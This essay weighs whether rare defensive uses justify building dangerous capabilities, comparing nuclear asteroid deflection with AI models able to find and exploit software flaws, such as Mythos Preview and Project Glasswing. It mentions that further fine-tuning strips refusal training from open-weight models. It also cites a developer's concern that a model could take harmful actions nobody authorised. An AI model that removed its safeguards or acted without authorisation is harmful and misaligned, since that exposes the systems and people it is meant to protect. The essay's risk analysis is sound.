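# When rare defensive uses justify building dangerous AI capabilities

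## What the question is, and the argument in six premises

Some technologies that could cause mass harm could also prevent it in the right circumstances. Governments and companies that develop such technologies sometimes justify the work by pointing to the protective use, even when they expect to need it rarely or never. People have long asked whether that reason is good enough for nuclear explosives, and the same question now arises for artificial intelligence.

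The nuclear version concerns asteroids. When the law scholar Koplow wrote *Planetary Defense* (2024), astronomers knew of no large asteroid on course to hit Earth, but they had found only about 43 percent of the estimated 25,000 that are more than 140 metres wide and could come near the planet. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. If one on course for Earth were found late or were very large, ramming it with a spacecraft might not push it hard enough, but a nuclear explosion might. The leading plan is to set off the explosive a short distance away, so that the energy vaporises some of the asteroid's surface and the escaping vapour pushes the rest onto a new path. Nobody has tried this, but the United States has kept some warhead parts for possible use against asteroids. There is interest in China too. *Nuking An Asteroid on Short Notice Could Save Us* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes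 new modelling by researchers at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology.

The AI version concerns models that can break into computers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Its competitor Anthropic had already given selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking for general release. Both companies say that defenders need such models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that defenders must therefore master the same skills first,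 under controlled conditions.

### The terms

A technology is dual-use if people can use it both to protect and to harm. Koplow's example is a knife, which is a weapon when used to threaten a person but not when used to slice an apple. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, notes in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* that nuclear "explosives" and nuclear "weapons" are the same physical objects, and that the choice of word depends on the purpose. Engineers speak of a nuclear explosive device when the task is non-military, such as stopping an asteroid.

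A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm if someone misused it, stole it or set it off by accident. Knives are dual-use, but they don't qualify because they can't cause harm on that scale. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition for computer attacks. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Both criteria depend on what the model can do, regardless of what its makers want it for. Attack-capable AI is AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human help, whoever runs it.

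A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an intruder could use. An exploit is a working method of attacking through that flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Defenders often write exploits themselves, because a working attack is the surest proof that a flaw is serious enough to fix. This is why OpenAI called cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that the company had deliberately trained for more cyber skill. Among other things, it can analyze a compiled program without seeing the source code, which is useful both to analysts looking for malware and to intruders looking for a way in.

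Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces) and run it privately, and the developer cannot take it back. Zhuo and colleagues add that even if such a model was trained to refuse harmful requests, an attacker can undo that by training it further on a small set of examples.

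A defensive use is one that prevents or reduces harm from a threat the holder did not create. Stopping an asteroid plainly qualifies. Using AI against attackers who have AI is less clear, because the attackers' models may come from the same industry that sells the defence.

### Five acts

People who argue about these technologies tend to conflate researching a capability, building it, keeping it, giving others access to it, and using it. These acts carry different risks, and a good reason for one may not be a reason for the next.

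Research need not lead to building. Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested whether X-rays from a nuclear explosion could push an asteroid, as Palmer (2025) describes in *The Nuclear Option*. They used thin foil to suspend pieces of quartz and fused silica, each 12 millimetres wide, in a vacuum, then turned a pocket of argon gas into a plasma that gave off a burst of X-rays. The burst cut the foil, releasing the samples, and vaporised about 4 percent of each sample's surface. The escaping gas drove the samples to roughly 70 metres per second. The experiment took 20 millionths of a second and used no nuclear explosive. Someone could think the experiment well worth doing and still see no reason to build a nuclear device.

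Research is much harder to separate from building in AI. OpenAI tested Astra, a model it was already developing, and found that it could not rule out Critical capability. *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Anthropic's model to general strength in coding and reasoning, which suggests that a laboratory can build a model capable of attacks without intending to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, treats building a Critical model as a hazard in itself. A model at the lower "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

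A reason to build something also doesn't settle whether to keep it. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train attacking agents inside audited cyber ranges, which are closed networks made for practice attacks, and to transfer what the agents learn into other agents that can only defend. If the transfer worked perfectly, the attacking agents would have served their purpose, and the builders would need another reason to keep them, such as the need for new lessons about next year's software. In the nuclear case, the explosives already exist, and a reason to keep them doesn't settle whether to develop new ones. Barbee, a NASA engineer and a contributor to Osburg, Blanc and colleagues' *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020), reported that existing devices would be enough for the most probable threats and that storing them in space would probably make missions perform worse. On that evidence,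 fear of asteroids is at most a reason to keep some of the existing devices, not to design new ones or put any into orbit.

Keeping a capability is also different from sharing it. Under the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons may not give anyone else a nuclear explosive device or control over one, and Koplow points out that this rule would constrain even a joint mission to save the planet. AI companies make a similar distinction. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra, and within days it offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of an older model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The company evidently thought that defenders' needs justified sharing the older model but not yet Astra. Publishing a model's weights would be the extreme form of sharing, since it permanently gives everyone access.

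Access to a capability does not permit every use of it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals models that block fewer of their requests, but in all three tiers Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. In-house and government red teams, which attack systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each test in advance. Space law separates possession from use even more sharply. Parties to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty may not set off a nuclear explosion in space for any purpose, and parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty may not station nuclear weapons there. Neither treaty stops a nuclear-armed state from keeping the same weapons on Earth.

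Koplow concludes that nuclear weapons should be among the possible responses to an asteroid. This claim is about using them in an emergency, so a reader could accept it and still oppose building any new warheads.

### The argument

The case for building a dangerous capability ahead of need, with its steps written out, rests on six premises:

1. The threat is grave, even if it is rare.
2. The capability would avert it.
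3. No safer means would avert it.
4. Nobody could build the capability in time once the threat had appeared.
5. Having the capability adds less harm than it averts.
6. Those who build it have the authority to take that risk for others.

Building is justified if all six premises are true, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, a terrible threat does not make up for a device that would not work, and even a device that works perfectly is not worth its risks if something safer would do. None of the premises is specific to rocks or computers, so they would also have to hold for an AI system that changes people's minds, if someone proposed building one as protection against hostile propaganda.

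It is easy to show that the threat is grave for the largest asteroids. An object a kilometre across would have catastrophic effects worldwide, and one 10 to 15 kilometres wide ended the age of the dinosaurs. Zhuo and colleagues describe a different kind of threat, a criminal without a state's resources who uses AI to attack thousands of targets cheaply and profits even if most attempts fail. Each loss may be modest, but the total makes the threat grave. Anthropic puts the present cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, while warning that it is hard to estimate. This threat is also common. Security teams can use attack-capable AI every working day, whereas a device for stopping asteroids might sit unused for centuries. Evidence that even the worst plausible case does limited damage, or is too improbable to plan for, would defeat the premise.

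A separate premise is that the capability would actually avert the harm. It is false if the capability would fail when needed, or if defenders could not act on what it gave them. We can't assume it holds for either nuclear devices or AI models. Osburg and colleagues warn that a nuclear device might spend years in deep space before use, exposed to temperature swings and radiation that weapon designers did not plan for. An AI model that finds a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it.

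Advocates put most of their effort into the premise that nothing safer would do, which fails if even one less dangerous method would work in the same circumstances. Baum (2019) argues in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* that if space agencies also use non-nuclear methods, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions. Zhuo and colleagues review the ways developers try to stop misuse of AI, such as filtering the training data, teaching models to refuse and restricting who gets access, and argue that all of them fail against an attacker with an open-weight model. That may well be right, but these are safeguards on AI models. Zhuo and colleagues deliberately leave aside system-level defences that use AI to strengthen traditional software security, so the failure of the safeguards cannot by itself show that only attacking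 agents will do. The premise can also become true through neglect. In a 2025 planning exercise about an invented asteroid impact, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of national space agencies, noted that delay in choosing which way to push the asteroid might leave nuclear devices as the only workable method (SMPAG 2025).

The next premise is that the capability must be built before the warning comes. If a government could build the device between the warning and the impact, it would not need to build one now, and research with a good set of plans would be enough. Preparing the rocket alone tends to take at least a couple of years, according to Osburg and colleagues. But since states already have nuclear explosives, the question for asteroids is mostly whether to keep them, and Koplow observes that opponents of nuclear abolition already cite asteroids as a reason not to disarm.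 For AI, the argument is that attackers will not announce when they have caught up. A credible plan for building the capability after the warning and before the harm would defeat this premise.

The premise about added harm calls for what Baum terms a risk-risk tradeoff analysis, which compares the risk a choice lowers with the risk it raises. The choice helps only if the reduction is larger than the increase. For nuclear deflection, the added risks are a greater chance of war and the deflection dilemma, the worry that whoever can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Baum reached no firm conclusion, but he judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would raise the overall risk. For attack-capable AI, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to severe harm: malicious people may use the model, or the model may take harmful actions that nobody authorised.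 The second danger exists even inside the company, before any customer uses the model. The premise is false if the risk of holding the capability, added up over the years of waiting, exceeds the risk it removes.

Even if the first five premises are true, the builder may have no right to proceed, because most of the people who bear the risk had no part in the decision. For asteroids, Koplow would rely on the UN Security Council, which could override the treaties for a single mission and decide which states take part and how many devices they use. Any of its five permanent members could veto this. With attack-capable AI, the laboratories have made many of the comparable choices themselves, sometimes with the US government. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).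 OpenAI has written that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", yet it sets the criteria for verifying defenders. The premise about authority fails if the people exposed to the risk never gave the builder that authority, either directly or through an institution entitled to act for them.

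## When only a nuclear explosive could stop an asteroid

Two of the six premises are about the device itself: that it would avert the harm, and that nothing safer would. For asteroids, whether these hold depends on the object's size and the warning time. A nuclear explosive is unnecessary against a small asteroid found decades ahead and might be useless against a very large one found months ahead. Any good case for the device would involve an asteroid between these extremes.

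### How an explosion moves an asteroid

A nuclear explosion near an asteroid, called a standoff detonation, acts on it mainly through radiation, because space has no air to carry a blast wave. As much as 70 to 80 percent of the energy can come out as X-rays, according to *Our Survival Might One Day Rely on Nuking a 'City Killer' Asteroid* (Starr, 2026). The X-rays vaporise a thin layer of surface rock, and the asteroid recoils as the vapour escapes. If a mass *m* of vapour leaves at speed *u*, an asteroid of mass *M* changes speed by *mu*/*M*. *The Deflector Selector* (2018), a method for ranking deflection technologies, also counts the smaller pushes from neutrons, gamma rays and bomb debris. It models only standoff explosions because they are easier to carry out than explosions on or under the surface.

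If a nuclear device explodes too close to an asteroid, it heats only a small patch of ground very intensely, and if it explodes too far away, most of the energy misses. *The Use of Nuclear Explosives To Disrupt or Divert Asteroids* (Dearborn, Patenaude and Managan, 2007) puts the best height at about 0.6 of the asteroid's radius. The team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a loose pile of rubble 1 kilometre wide with a mass of about a billion tonnes. In the simulation, a 100-kiloton device 300 metres up delivered 11.5 kilotons to the surface (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). Twenty seconds later, about 30,000 tonnes of material had left. About 99 percent of the asteroid held together, and the team expected its speed to end up changed by about 6.5 millimetres per second.

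Even such a small change in speed can be enough. Suppose an asteroid is on a circular orbit at Earth's distance from the Sun, moving at 30 kilometres per second, and an explosion speeds it up by 1 centimetre per second ten years before the collision. That increase of one part in three million widens the orbit slightly and lengthens each lap by three times that fraction, or one part in a million. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so each lap takes about 32 seconds longer. After ten laps the asteroid is about 316 seconds late, which at 30 kilometres per second is about 9,500 kilometres. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so an asteroid that was heading for the centre of the planet arrives after the planet has moved out of its path.

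The calculation leaves out Earth's gravity, which bends nearby paths inwards, so a shift of 9,500 kilometres might produce a very narrow miss or no miss at all. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) takes 15,000 kilometres as a safe shift, which requires a push of roughly 1 centimetre per second applied ten years ahead. The calculation also assumes that the push is exactly along the direction of travel, that no other planet interferes, and that the two orbits cross at a reasonable angle. Dearborn and colleagues tested four orbits. On one, a push at the point nearest the Sun changed the orbital period eight times as much as the same push at the farthest point. On another, the asteroid ran almost parallel to Earth, and even 5 centimetres per second applied 25 years ahead was not enough.

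As a rough guide, the shift is three times the speed change multiplied by the time remaining. With one year instead of ten, the push must be ten times as large for the same shift. A large enough push would break the asteroid apart. The simulated rubble pile's gravity could hold only material moving slower than about half a metre per second.

When a gentle push would come too late, the alternative is to break the asteroid up on purpose. *Lessons learned from NASA's DART impact about disrupting rubble-pile asteroids* (2024) defines disruption as ejecting at least half of the original mass. A buried charge does this well, because the surrounding rock absorbs energy that would otherwise escape into space. Dearborn and colleagues simulated a 900-kiloton explosion 10 metres under the surface of the same rubble pile, 1,000 days before impact, and tracked up to 750,000 fragments. On three of the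 four orbits, no more than about one part in 10,000 of the mass still hit Earth, in pieces that averaged 10 metres across. On the nearly parallel orbit, 2 percent did, which they called "far from adequate".

Dearborn and colleagues then gave the asteroid a solid core. The explosion stripped off the rubble, and the shock passed through the core and threw material off the far side, but the core changed speed by only 8 millimetres per second. On most of the orbits, it would still hit with an energy near 30,000 megatons. The same device, used on the same day against an asteroid of the same size, could therefore work very well or fail badly depending on what was inside. This uncertainty is the main weakness in the premise that the device would avert the harm, and it is why the team wanted a spacecraft to study any threatening asteroid before anyone tried to move it.

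### What the safer methods can do

The best-tested alternative is the kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that changes an asteroid's path by hitting it. The asteroid's speed changes by β*mU*/*M*, where *m* and *U* are the mass and relative speed of the spacecraft, *M* is the mass of the asteroid, and β measures how much debris flying backwards adds to the push. β is 1 if there is no such debris, and the National Research Council thought it would usually fall between 1 and 10.

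On September 26, 2022, NASA tried this with DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test. The spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and changed the moon's orbital period by 33 minutes (Howells, 2024, *What would happen if we nuked an asteroid?*). DART showed that a spacecraft can measurably move a small asteroid, but not that the method works at every size, since an asteroid ten times as wide has about a thousand times the mass and needs about a thousand times the push. The European Space Agency's Hera mission is due to examine the pair in late 2026, which should help researchers predict how other asteroids would respond.

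A gravity tractor is gentler. A spacecraft hovers beside the asteroid for years, and its gravity slowly pulls the asteroid off course. This works almost regardless of what the asteroid is made of, but the force is tiny. An ion-beam spacecraft also stays nearby, but pushes the asteroid by firing a stream of charged particles at its surface. Zhang, Walsh and colleagues (2016) simulated deflection by laser in *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy*, but the same thrust has the same effect whatever produces it. In their example, 2 newtons, about the weight of an apple or two, shifted a 325-metre asteroid by two Earth radii over 15 years. The shift grows with the square of the time, so pushing for half as long gives only a quarter of the shift.

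The National Research Council's estimates of where each method stops being enough are rough, because density, orbit and β all vary:

| Method | Largest asteroid, roughly | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation and shelter | 100 m | Days to weeks |
| Gravity tractor | 100 m | About 40 years |
| One kinetic impactor, launched within six months | 100 m | 1 to 2 years |
| Ten kinetic impactors | 500 m | About 10 years |
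| Ten kinetic impactors | 750 m | About 40 years |
| Standoff nuclear explosion | Several kilometres | Decades |

A gravity tractor could handle a larger asteroid if, before hitting Earth, the asteroid would have to pass through a "keyhole", a small region near Earth where the planet's gravity would bend it onto a collision course for a later visit. Steering an asteroid around a keyhole takes much less force, but fewer than 10 percent of threatening asteroids would have to pass through one.

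The council concluded that nuclear explosives were the only option for asteroids wider than 500 metres with only months or years of warning. *Feasibility study on the defense of near Earth asteroids* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined different sizes, densities and warning times. According to the South China Morning Post, Zhang's team put the limit lower, finding that kinetic impact could divert only asteroids under 140 metres, or up to 350 metres with 50 years' warning. The council's larger figures assumed ten spacecraft, so part of the disagreement may be about how many rockets the world would launch in an emergency.

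Short warnings are a realistic assumption. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulated how a new survey telescope in Chile would detect asteroids on course to hit Earth. The median warning was 1,218 days, a little over three years, for asteroids wider than 140 metres, and 106 days for those between 50 and 140 metres. Three years is far too short for a gravity tractor and tight for a fleet of kinetic impactors.

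Some researchers dispute that nuclear explosives are the only answer even then. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wants to break asteroids up with an array of fast penetrators, which need not be nuclear, and thinks this could deal with objects up to about a kilometre wide at short notice. The fragments would be small enough to burst in the atmosphere. *Optical and Acoustic Ground Effects Simulations from Terminal Defense Asteroid Disruption* (Bailey, 2024) models the flashes and shock waves that people on the ground would experience. In *Enhanced Asteroid Deflector*, Li proposes that a spacecraft collect a rock in space and ram the asteroid with it, which would make the impactor much heavier. Li calls this a conceptual study, and nobody has flown either system. If one of them worked as hoped, there could be a safer option in most of the cases where people now expect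 to need a nuclear device. It therefore seems worth funding both, but too early to rely on either.

### Simulations of a late rescue

The best-known study of a late nuclear intervention is *Late-time small body disruptions for planetary defense* (King and colleagues, 2021). Its target was a one-fifth scale model of the asteroid Bennu, 100 metres wide. *Late-time Nuclear Disruption in the PDC 2021 Scenario* (King, Bruck Syal and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up. They modelled the asteroid as uniform granite with 25 percent of its volume in tiny pores, and simulated a 1-megaton explosion 15 metres above its equator. The asteroid absorbed about 60 kilotons, five times as much energy as Dearborn's rubble pile received in the gentle push, and had roughly a thousandth of the mass, so it flew apart. The fragments spread outwards at about 49 metres per second while the whole cloud moved off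 course at 47.

King and colleagues then simulated the fragments' paths under the gravity of the Sun, the planets and the other fragments. On all five orbits tested, 99.9 percent of the mass missed Earth if the explosion came two months before impact, according to Padilla (2021), in *Late-time small-body asteroid disruptions can protect the Earth*. To approximate larger asteroids, the team cut the fragments' speeds to a tenth. In that case 99 percent of the mass still missed, but the explosion had to come six months before impact. This is a much weaker test than simulating a larger asteroid directly, because it assumes that a larger one would break up in the same way, only more slowly.

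The result is stronger evidence that the device would work than that people would need it. A 100-metre asteroid is near the upper limit of what evacuation alone can handle. Two months might be enough time to evacuate a region, but evacuation would not save its buildings. Whether a safer method "would avert the harm" therefore depends on whether the harm means the deaths or the destruction of a city.

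In *Nuclear Mitigation of Hypothetical Asteroid Threats in Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics*, Santistevan, Burkey and colleagues (2026) modelled a somewhat larger target with a more realistic shape, a porous, Bennu-shaped asteroid 160 metres wide. They ran three detailed simulations of a 1-megaton explosion near it, varying the distance of the explosion and how easily the rock cracked. The cracking data came from two meteorites, one that fell at Chelyabinsk in Russia and one from Nigeria. In the longest run, with the device 10 metres from the surface, the shock fully damaged 98.2 percent of the material, and about 97 percent was moving fast enough to escape the asteroid's gravity. The team judged disruption highly likely in two of the three cases. To miss Earth, however, the fragments would still need time to spread.

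Chinese researchers have studied much bigger asteroids. *Analysis of Defense Technology for Large-Sized Near-Earth Asteroids* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study that Tomaswick describes, compared two ways of exploding a 3-megaton device inside a crater on an asteroid 1 kilometre wide. Using a shallow crater would change the asteroid's speed by 9.2 centimetres per second, and using a 30-metre crater would change it by 30 or more. By the simple arithmetic above, with a year's lead the first would shift the asteroid about 8,700 kilometres, which is barely enough, and the second about 28,000, which is comfortably enough.

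The deep-crater method works better but takes longer. A spacecraft must match the asteroid's orbit, survey the surface, land two projectiles on exactly the same spot and then send the device in after them. Fox Weather reports that the researchers intend this method for large asteroids with ample warning, and the shallow-crater method for emergencies. The shallow-crater method is quicker, but the device must survive a high-speed collision and go off within microseconds of the right moment. *Using Impact Flash to Initiate Nuclear Explosive Devices in Planetary Defense Missions* (Boslough, TerBeek and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the flash of light from the collision as the trigger. Wang's team modelled the asteroid as solid basalt, whereas many real asteroids are piles of rubble.

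An asteroid's shape also makes its deflection harder to predict. Most earlier simulations used spheres, but on a lumpy asteroid the vapour leaves in many directions and some of the push cancels out. *Efficient computation of vapor ejecta over asteroid geometries during pulsed energy deflection*, by Moore and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories (2026), presents an algorithm that handles real shapes more than 1,600 times faster than older ones, and uses it to predict the deflection of three very different asteroids, Bennu, Itokawa and Golevka. According to Gough (2026), in *Asteroids' Oddball Shapes Make Deflecting Them Challenging*, the team stressed that the result depends on surface features that are often unknown. A faster algorithm therefore helps only if somebody has already measured the asteroid, and a late discovery may not leave enough time to do that.

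The physics of the push looks sound. Sandia produced it in miniature in a laboratory experiment with X-rays, and Mary Burkey, one of the Livermore physicists, told the news agency AFP that matching her calculations to real data made them more credible. But nobody has tried it on an asteroid. A nuclear device would plausibly work on bodies from about 100 metres to a kilometre across, though confidence falls as the asteroid gets bigger, the time gets shorter and the inside gets harder to guess. The council saw no existing technology that could stop the very largest impactors. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) argues that an array of nuclear penetrators could stop a 10-kilometre object found six months ahead, but this is a calculation about rockets and devices that nobody has assembled.

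### The case against

In *Nuclear Nonsolution* (2018), the planetary astronomers Marcialis, Barlow and Lebofsky respond to an article that favoured nuclear explosives against asteroids 10 to 50 metres wide. They conclude that the nuclear option "is no option at all". They argue that an explosion would break an iron asteroid rather than vaporise it, so Earth would be hit by many fragments instead of one object. If the explosion came 100 days before impact, they calculate, the cloud of fragments would be just 17,000 kilometres wide on arrival, not much wider than Earth. Most asteroids are stony and weakly bound, so any sudden blow would break them too. A failed first attempt would probably rule out a second, since at 11 kilometres per second a fragment the size of a grain of rice could destroy the next spacecraft. They would rather find asteroids early and move them gently, with gravity tractors,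 lasers, small rockets or paint that changes how sunlight pushes on the surface.

They are right that nobody needs a nuclear device for the asteroids they had in mind. At that size, evacuation is often enough. But their general conclusion does not follow, because people who defend the nuclear option today mostly intend it for objects that are large or found late. Even King prefers kinetic impactors when there are decades to act. Paint and gravity tractors would not help against a kilometre-wide asteroid three years away.

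The hailstorm argument depends on how fast the fragments move. A cloud 17,000 kilometres wide after 100 days has been spreading at only about 1 metre per second in each direction. King's fragments moved at 49 metres per second, which over the same 100 days would make a cloud about 850,000 kilometres wide, more than twice the distance to the Moon. Almost all of it would miss Earth. But the concern Marcialis and colleagues raise is valid if the asteroid breaks up weakly. When King and colleagues cut the speeds to a tenth in an invented impact scenario, 10 percent of the mass still hit Earth after two months of spreading. A weak disruption could be worse than none if it dropped large pieces on places the original asteroid would not have affected.

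DART later weakened the claim that any sudden blow would break a weak asteroid, because Dimorphos stayed in one piece when the impact changed its orbit. *Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (Schäfer, Malamud and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations showing that a carefully chosen impactor can give a useful push with little risk of disruption. But these results strengthen the case for kinetic impactors at least as much as for nuclear devices. The warning about second attempts still stands, and Dearborn and colleagues give a similar one about late deflection, which they call "all or nothing".

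### What "last resort" means

King calls nuclear disruption a defence of last resort, and Moore's team uses the same phrase. It often means little more than "something we would rather not do". The asteroid case allows a stricter definition. A dangerous capability is a last resort against a particular threat if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Using it would probably prevent the harm in question, or greatly reduce it, after allowing for any new harm that the use itself causes.
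2. Every less dangerous method that is ready, or that people could make ready in the time left, has failed or would probably fail to do the same.
3. Waiting to see whether a safer method works would leave too little time to use the capability.

By this definition, a nuclear explosive is not a last resort against a 100-metre asteroid ten years away, because a kinetic impactor would probably be enough. It probably is a last resort against a kilometre-wide rubble pile three years away. If the same asteroid has a solid core, the explosive may not qualify, because it might not work and so would fail the first condition, even if nothing else could stop the asteroid. Because the label depends on the situation, nobody can apply it permanently to a stockpile.

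## Whether cyber defence needs AI that can attack

For asteroids, size and warning time roughly determine whether anything short of a nuclear explosive would work. Computer security has no such simple measure, because defenders look after millions of programs and attackers keep changing their methods. The same two premises apply, that the capability would avert the harm and that nothing safer would, but testing them requires looking at which skills defenders use and what they have achieved with them.

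### The argument for teaching AI to hack

Zhuo and colleagues begin with the attacker's costs. Breaking into a particular company's systems used to take skilled people weeks or months, so criminals either concentrated on a few rich targets or sent the same crude attack to everyone. A tailored attack pays when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of trying. If an attack on a small firm has a 1% chance of bringing in $5,000, each attempt is worth $50 on average. Few experts would work for that, but an AI agent might cost less to run, and it can try thousands of firms.

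The next step in the argument is that human defenders cannot keep up. Many security tools scan for traces of known attacks, but an AI agent can change its method whenever it meets an obstacle. Once inside a network, it can behave like an ordinary user and read through the victim's files to work out what is worth stealing. Without AI, most criminals could not put that much work into each victim.

The argument so far supports automating defence, which does not require AI that can attack. Zhuo and colleagues say defenders should also train attacking agents, and do so before criminals do, because tools for detecting flaws reveal little about how an attacker would use those flaws. An agent that attacks a copy of the system shows which flaws a criminal could reach, combine and profit from.

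Predicting which flaws attackers would choose is more useful when defenders can't fix every flaw quickly. The prediction would matter a great deal to a company with thousands of unrepaired flaws and very little to one that repaired every flaw as soon as it appeared.

Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping attacking agents in closed cyber ranges and passing on only their lessons. Every version of an agent would take standard tests, and its score would determine where it may run. The ranges would have no route to the internet and would keep tamper-evident logs of every action. The lessons would leave as suggested patches, tests that show whether a flaw has come back, and training material for defensive agents. Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment showing that this transfer works. They also argue that access controls fail because restricted models leak or others copy them, yet their plan depends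 on keeping outsiders away from the attacking agents. A few isolated networks are probably easier to guard than a product with many customers, but one theft could undo the plan.

They consider two reasons to doubt the urgency: criminals might avoid tools that often fail, and AI progress might stall. They reply to the first that early phishing kits were also unreliable but still made money. As for the second, AI progress has since continued. In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues listed 28.9 percent as the best score on CyberGym, a test in which a model reads a description of an old flaw in real software and must crash the program. By June, Claude Mythos Preview had nearly reached the test's ceiling, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation.

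### Finding a flaw, proving it and fixing it

Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space that holds 32 characters without checking the name's length. Finding the flaw means noticing the missing check, perhaps among millions of lines of code. Many agents can search different parts of the program at once.

Proving that an attacker could exploit the flaw is a different task. A name that is too long might only crash the program, and modern systems have protections that stop many such errors from doing worse. An attacker has to work out which input overwrites the right part of memory, and often has to combine several flaws. Fixing the flaw requires different knowledge, about what the program is for, because a careless check might reject real customers' names. Someone must then test and release the new version, and users must install it.

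Defenders always need to find and fix flaws, but they can usually prove a flaw is real without building a full exploit. Two of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review help to show the difference. CyberGym counts a success only if the model's input crashes the old version of a program and leaves the patched version running. That is usually enough to convince a maintainer, the person who looks after the program, that the flaw is real and the repair works. ExploitBench goes much further. It uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers, and scores models on a ladder of 16 abilities, with the ability to run any code at the top. A defender who intends to repair the flaw anyway rarely needs to demonstrate that much.

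The exception is when there are too many flaws to repair at once. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks tested Mythos Preview and reported that it could chain minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which of those flaws to fix. This supports the claim about prediction, at least for companies with many flaws to repair.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use it to repair important software before any public release. Anthropic (2026) named as launch partners the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. The programme had about 50 partners by late May. Anthropic offered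 up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them in those two categories. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic raised the partners' total to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times as large. The figure does not show how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

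Outsiders can check more of the work on open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes the totals on a dashboard. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied its May 22 figures to a security mailing list. The newest figures on the dashboard are from November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

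| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, partly because maintainers had more time, but it is still small. The main obstacle is human labour. Anthropic sends some findings to outside security firms, which reproduce them and judge how serious they are. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the flaws reported to maintainers had been through this review. The other 3,225 went straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

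VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, gives a much harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is misleading, though both numbers are on Anthropic's site. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws. The larger figure in VulnCheck's comparison is also a poor denominator, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. It counts every crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked them, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

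Some of VulnCheck's other evidence is more damaging. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed only six, all of low severity, with nine still undecided. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. This matters for the claim about prediction because a tool that rates nine in ten flaws as high or critical gives little help in choosing which to fix first.

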